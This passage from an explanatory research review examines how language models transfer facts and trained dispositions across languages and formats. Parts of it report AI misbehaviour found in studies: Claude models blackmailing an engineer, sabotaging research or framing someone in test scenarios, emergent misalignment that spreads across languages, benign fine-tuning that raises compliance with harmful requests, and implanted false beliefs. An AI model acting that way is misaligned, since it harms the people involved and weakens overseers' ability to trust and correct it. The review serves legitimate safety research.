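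### A two-step question that goes wrong in Italian

When a question requires two facts, recall can fail at more points. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian.

They traced which neurons (single units that respond to particular content) and attention heads (which move information from one token's position to another) most affected each answer. The same neurons represented the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic, and seven of the ten most important heads were the same in the four languages compared. But one head that took information from "America" neurons in the English question took it from "Canada" neurons in the Italian one.

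Amplifying the "America" neurons and suppressing the "Canada" ones changed the Italian answer to "Washington". Because this intervention supplied the middle step, it shows that the model can get from the United States to Washington in Italian, but not that the model could have found Faris's citizenship. Misrouting can't be the only error, because Toronto isn't the capital of Canada.

Sun and colleagues also trained only the most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. They tested the model on questions that were not in this training set.

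| Parts trained | English | Japanese | Italian | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| 40 most important heads | 27.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| 100 least important heads | 26.7% | 17.1% | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| Whole model | 12.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% | 15.2% |

Japanese examples are unlikely to have taught the model the facts needed for other questions in Italian, so the Italian gain is some evidence that the model already knew enough to answer more of them. But English improved twice as much as Italian, so the training seems to have helped with two-step questions in general, not just with a fault in the weaker languages. Training the least important heads also produced about two thirds of the average gain, so it is doubtful that the failure was specific to the chosen heads.

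### Features that several languages share

Recall across languages would be easier if a model represented meanings in the same way in all of them. To look for shared representations, researchers break a model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one kind of content, such as smallness. One tool for finding them is a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce what parts of the model compute:

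z_i = ReLU(W_i h_i + b_i)

m_k = Σ_{i≤k} D_{i→k} z_i + c_k

Here h_i is the input to the feed-forward part of layer i (the part that processes each token separately), and z_i lists how active each feature is. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training keeps most features inactive at any moment. The second line adds up the contributions of features from layer k and all earlier layers to approximate layer k's output, m_k. W, D, b and c are learned. This breakdown lets researchers trace how one feature affects later ones and, eventually, the answer.

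In a 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labeled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation.

They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. These swaps show that the output depends on the shared features, as the definition of a language-independent concept requires. However, the synonym swap worked only when feature activity was about four times its normal level.

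The researchers also compared the features active in whole paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, rechecked these results and found that the overlap grows with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first ones, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. They think the model builds a fuller understanding as it reads. If so, the short questions in most transfer tests may make shared knowledge harder to retrieve. The result is preliminary, and they didn't test recall.

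English might seem necessary as a common reference point, but Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found otherwise. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model without any English. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

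score = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

The value p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores peaked in the middle layers for every mixture, and the model without English showed the same pattern. However, a high score doesn't prove that a feature represents a meaning, since a feature that responds to the end of a sentence could also score 1.

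Harrasse and colleagues attribute the remaining failures outside English partly to weak features in the late layers, which turn shared content into words of a particular language. In Arabic, the tokenizer also splits many words into small pieces, so the early layers have to reassemble them. In both cases, a model could represent the right concept and still give a wrong answer.

A model that shares concepts across languages may still not share every fact. Words for "small" and "large" are common in every language, so the model has many opportunities to connect them across languages. But it may link a fact from a few German documents either to the shared concepts or just to internal states that only German text produces.

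### Do English texts affect Korean answers?

Influence functions address this from the training side. They estimate how a model's output would change if one more copy of a given text were in its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from this formula:

influence of text z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, f for the log probability of a chosen answer, and L for the model's prediction error on text z. The gradients ∇f and ∇L show how each would change with small changes to the weights. H describes how sharply the overall training error curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to changes that do little harm elsewhere. A text has positive influence if learning from it would also make the answer more likely.

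Grosse and colleagues identified the English texts with the most influence on certain English prompts and responses, then measured the influence of those texts on Korean and Turkish translations of the same prompts and responses. In an 810-million-parameter model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence increased with model size, up to the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

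The same change appeared within English. One prompt asked an AI assistant to agree to be shut down. In the small model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top texts shared few tokens with the exchange but resembled it in theme. One was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer wants its crew to stay.

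This is early evidence that larger models rely less on token overlap, but it comes from few examples and an approximate method. The estimates cover only small changes around the finished model and only its feed-forward weights, and they could miss larger reorganizations during training. Even in the largest model, a text lost most of its influence when it gave the answer before the words of the prompt, so learning still depended on word order.

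### One fact or two copies?

Right answers in both languages don't prove that the model uses the same stored fact for both. A model that read about Tobias Meister in German and again in Korean may have learned the fact separately in each language. An experimenter can test this by changing what the model has learned in one language and checking whether its answers change in the other.

Ifergan and colleagues studied 13 languages. They chose 500 facts that a model knew in each language, edited the model to give a false answer for each fact, and asked about the same facts in the other languages. If the model stores Bach's birthplace once for both English and Russian, an English edit that changes it from Eisenach to another city should also change the Russian answer. The study compared *consistency*, which is essentially the transfer score, with *sharing*, which is the fraction of successful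 edits in one language whose false answer also appears in another.

For BLOOM, the multilingual model in the study, consistency averaged 36% between languages with different scripts, but sharing was only 8.4%. The two measures could also rank language pairs in opposite orders. Models were more consistent between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages, yet edits spread better among the Cyrillic ones.

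The 8.4% probably understates how much the languages share, because ROME and MEMIT can miss a shared fact when the name changes script. The measure also counts only the intended false answer. If an English edit makes the model give a third city in Russian, the edit has disturbed something that both languages use, but it scores the same as if the Russian answer had stayed correct. Reporting these two outcomes separately would make the test more informative, because only an unchanged correct answer suggests a separate copy, and even then the edit may have missed a shared copy.

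Removing one copy of a fact from the training data avoids the weaknesses of editing, and Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment can be read as doing this. On facts the model knew in English, its Persian accuracy was 61.6% after random Persian sentences were removed, but 39.9% after every Persian sentence about the subjects was removed. About a third of the answers that agreed with English therefore depended on Persian text about the same people and places. Some of these answers may not have depended on a second copy of the fact, because the deletions also made the model worse at recognizing the Persian names.

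## Do trained dispositions cross languages and formats?

Dorrick's rhyming is a disposition rather than a single fact because it should appear in replies to almost any question. Developers can teach a disposition by describing it or by giving examples. They can also tie it to one named character or try to change how the model behaves in general.

| | One named character | The model's general conduct |
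|---|---|---|
| Taught by description | Documents stating that Dorrick answers in rhyme | Stories about AI systems that behave well |
| Taught by example | Rhymed replies labeled as Dorrick's | Thousands of replies that give bad medical advice |

An unfamiliar spelling of Dorrick's name could stop a model from rhyming, but it can't block a general habit, which needs no name.

### Acting on a description

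In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested the first kind of teaching on GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. They described seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The test prompts named the chatbot but didn't mention its task.

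Before training, the largest GPT-3 model performed 2% of the tasks correctly. Training on 300 copies of one description per chatbot raised this to at most 6%, which the researchers attributed to scoring noise. With 300 different wordings of each description instead, the model reached 17%. When the training data also showed three other chatbots performing their own tasks, accuracy rose to 37%.

Scores differed widely between tasks. In the 37% condition, the model scored 100% on Quokka's task, 70% on antonyms, 60% on calling codes and 0% on answering in German. Quokka's sentence appears word for word in its description, so the model could produce it through surface association alone. A model that succeeded only as Quokka would average 14%, which makes the 17% average less impressive. The antonyms and calling codes are better evidence because the descriptions contained no examples of either.

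The layout of the prompt also mattered, with the same model's average ranging from 5% to 42% across seven layouts. In the harder version, which named only the chatbot's company, no model averaged more than 9%. Yet with one layout, GPT-3 models answered most of the harder version's questions in German, a task the largest had failed completely in the easier version.

Even the smallest models learned to recall, when given new prompts, a description of what a chatbot does, but they improved much less at acting on it.

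### Descriptions that show only after more training

A description can influence a model without visibly changing its behavior. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior. The model wrote film reviews as Pangolin. It received up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 more for writing in German, though the prompt never mentioned German.

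After 500 training steps, the model wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A second model, trained without the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the bonus. The first model went on to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so a disposition first tied to one name had become fairly general.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, found a similar hidden effect without using rewards. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated behaviors, and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 generated documents about each character. After training on the documents alone, the models showed neither of a character's behaviors. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 examples of the first behavior and tested for the second.

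The second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models trained on the examples without the documents. Hahm and colleagues based the experiment on the idea that strengthening one trait leads a model to adopt a character who has it, along with that character's other traits.

The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B displayed the second behavior in two further tests. In one, the researchers trained it on examples of a different but similar first behavior. In the other, they instructed the model to show the first behavior, without giving it examples.

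| Character | First behavior | Second behavior | After training on a similar behavior | After an instruction to show the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 0% (a teacher), 4% (Mickey) | 45% |

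When trained on the right first behavior, Qwen3.5-9B showed the second in at least 49% of replies, so the effect is fairly specific. The Acaciawl documents may have taught this specificity directly, because the instructions for writing them included the claim that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Quanquer's instructions had no such rule, so its results are better evidence.

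The words "owl" and "acacia" often appearing together can't easily explain the results, since a question about a favorite tree doesn't mention owls. Hahm and colleagues also brought out the second behavior by adding the first behavior's internal pattern to the model's activity. This worked even after they removed the part of the pattern that pointed toward the second behavior. The link therefore doesn't depend on the word "owl" being in the prompt, though it could still be an association between ideas rather than a belief about a character.

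Such links can also form chains. When a second set of documents described another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training on Ducky's style of explanation led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of replies. No document described both that style and the whisky recommendation.

### From documents to decisions

Berglund and colleagues trained models that were weak by current standards, mostly on short descriptions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 varied documents for each false statement. One set of documents treated it as normal to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

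The model usually acted and reasoned as though the false statement were true. It also defended most of the false statements when a second model argued against them. Putting the statement in the prompt worked about as well for the practical tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method whose English edits worked well in German, rarely affected the practical tasks. Varied documents also carried over to new tasks better than paraphrases of a single text, much as varied request forms helped with capitals.

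A model's response to an obviously false statement could depend on the form of the request. After reading that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Testing only one of these formats would have made the belief look either solid or absent.

Anthropic has used similar documents to change a model's general behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional situations where they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and in the tests the model had to act rather than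 describe good behavior.

The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples, some of which showed the model facing dilemmas much like those in the test. Others showed it advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so both the situation and the model's role differed from those in the test. The table gives the average rate of bad conduct in the three kinds of test.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Bad conduct |
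|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and reasons for it | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the text. If the model had learned mainly from surface resemblance, the similar dilemmas should have helped most per token. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader audit. However, the quality of the replies accounts for much of this. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of bad conduct was 19%.

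Even general conduct can depend on a name. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". Some of the good behavior from its earlier training was therefore tied to the name of its usual character.

### Bad conduct learned in English

All of these experiments changed the format but stayed in one language. The clearest evidence on transfer across languages comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. A model trained to give bad medical advice might also recommend crime to someone who needs money. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* reports the effect in nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

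*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports what happened when researchers trained Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English examples. They tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behavior carried over to every language, and was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a shared "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity that accompanies bad behavior.

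Token overlap is a poor explanation for the results in Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, which don't use the Latin alphabet, so the models must have learned something that applies beyond English words. But the correlation with the shared direction doesn't show that the direction causes the transfer, since languages that a model knows well may both overlap more and produce clearer bad replies.

Scoring is another difficulty. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual scoring method finds misalignment in Qwen3-4B even after training on harmless data, partly because it counts replies that don't fit the definition. A fair test in Hindi or Hausa should therefore include a model trained on harmless English examples, to measure how much harmless training alone changes its behavior.

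### Harmless training with uneven effects

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured such changes directly in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and replies in English and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small models on one language at a time, then gave them 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language. The table shows how often two of the models complied before and after training.

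| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |

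Training in Hindi made both models comply with more harmful requests in English than training in English did. The effect clearly crossed languages, and words shared between Hindi and English can't explain it. But Llama's tendency to comply rose in English and fell in Hindi after the same training, so the training didn't simply strengthen or weaken one tendency shared across languages. Larger models showed similar differences between languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, although training in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance in English.

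Changes in general ability don't explain these results well, because scores on a knowledge test rose with compliance in some models and fell in others. The exception is the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which also complied with fewer harmless requests and so may just have become worse at answering. Hawkins and colleagues tested the English-trained models only in English, so their experiment shows that effects transfer into English but doesn't test whether they transfer out of it.

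Evidence on whether languages share the tendency to refuse is also mixed. *Who Transfers Safety?* identifies neurons that support refusal in several languages, and finds that suppressing them makes a model less safe in all of those languages. By contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that the internal directions for refusal in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili are almost unrelated to the English one in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. The suppression result is stronger evidence of sharing because suppression changes the model's behavior, but it may not apply to languages the model handles poorly.

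Safety training in English can nonetheless improve behavior in other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* reports that English training raised the average share of safe replies across five languages from 57.0% to 75.4%. Training on translated prompts and reasoning raised it to 84.2%, so English training achieved about two thirds of that gain. The average doesn't show how much each language improved.

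Scoring can reintroduce token overlap even when the disposition is general. In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) trained models by example to coach users with questions, and tested them in seven languages. The behavior carried over well to closely related languages and less well to more distant ones. But replies were scored as questioning if they ended in a question mark, which is the same character in all seven languages, so a model could raise its score by learning to produce one token. The first stage of training also used a multilingual dataset, so this wasn't a clean test of transfer from one language.

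### A change of dialect

A disposition can weaken even without a change of language. In a small experiment, a researcher tested a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model that had learned bad conduct from bad medical advice in Standard American English. The researcher asked it the same questions in that dialect and in African American Vernacular English, and GPT-4o scored ten replies to each version.

The original model behaved almost identically in both dialects. The misaligned one behaved better in African American Vernacular English on most questions and worse on a few. This is weak evidence because it comes from so few questions and only one model, but it suggests that some of the bad behavior was tied to the style of the training text. The two dialects share most of their words and grammar, so a language barrier probably doesn't explain the difference.

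The researcher also trained the model on about 7,000 examples. Half were bad replies to requests in African American Vernacular English, and half were good replies to requests in Standard American English. The model then behaved worse in African American Vernacular English on every question. It had learned to use the dialect as a cue, much as Blum and colleagues' models used the language of a sentence when recalling a birthplace.

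### Do dispositions transfer better than facts?

Bad conduct learned in English appeared in all the languages tested with Tiny Aya, whereas models fine-tuned on invented facts often recall fewer than half of them in a second language. This comparison is not a fair test of whether dispositions transfer better than facts, because showing a general disposition is much easier for a model than recalling a specific fact.

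Lasik and colleagues' models had to learn which of 20 cities each of 400 people lived in. If the cities are random and equally likely, that takes 400 × log₂20, or about 1,700 bits (one bit answers one yes-or-no question). Making a model more likely to give harmful answers takes far less new information. The model can already recognize harmful answers in every language it handles well, and thousands of training examples all push it in the same direction.

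Training also seems to favor general changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the kind of task it was trained on, but that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Misbehaving only in English would be another restriction, and training on English examples does little to favor it. The dialect results suggest that models sometimes learn such restrictions anyway.

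Tests of general conduct are also easier to pass. A question about where somebody lives has one right answer, but a model can behave badly in many ways. A small shift in a common tendency can therefore produce a measurable effect in many languages, even if only part of what the model learned affects its behavior in each language.

Dispositions lose their advantage over facts when they belong to a named character. Berglund and colleagues' models learned both from the same descriptions of a character called Pangolin, and they were better at stating what Pangolin does than at doing it. The comparison was only in English, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model to do better when it must also recognize a foreign spelling of "Pangolin".

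No one appears to have published the test that would settle this, which is to train a model on descriptions of a named character's disposition in one language and test it in another, with the name respelled. For Dorrick, researchers would train the model on English documents, then ask it in Arabic, with the name in Arabic letters, to say who Dorrick is, describe how Dorrick answers, and answer a question about eggs as Dorrick. If the model said that Dorrick rhymes and could rhyme in Arabic on request, but answered as Dorrick in prose, the fact would have transferred without the disposition. A model trained on documents about someone else would provide the baseline.

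Hahm and colleagues' method could avoid relying on the name. Researchers could train a model on English documents about Ducky, then on Arabic examples of science explained in the style of a rubber duck, and test whether it starts to discourage friendships in Arabic. The style would be the cue, so the model wouldn't have to recognize "Ducky" in Arabic letters.
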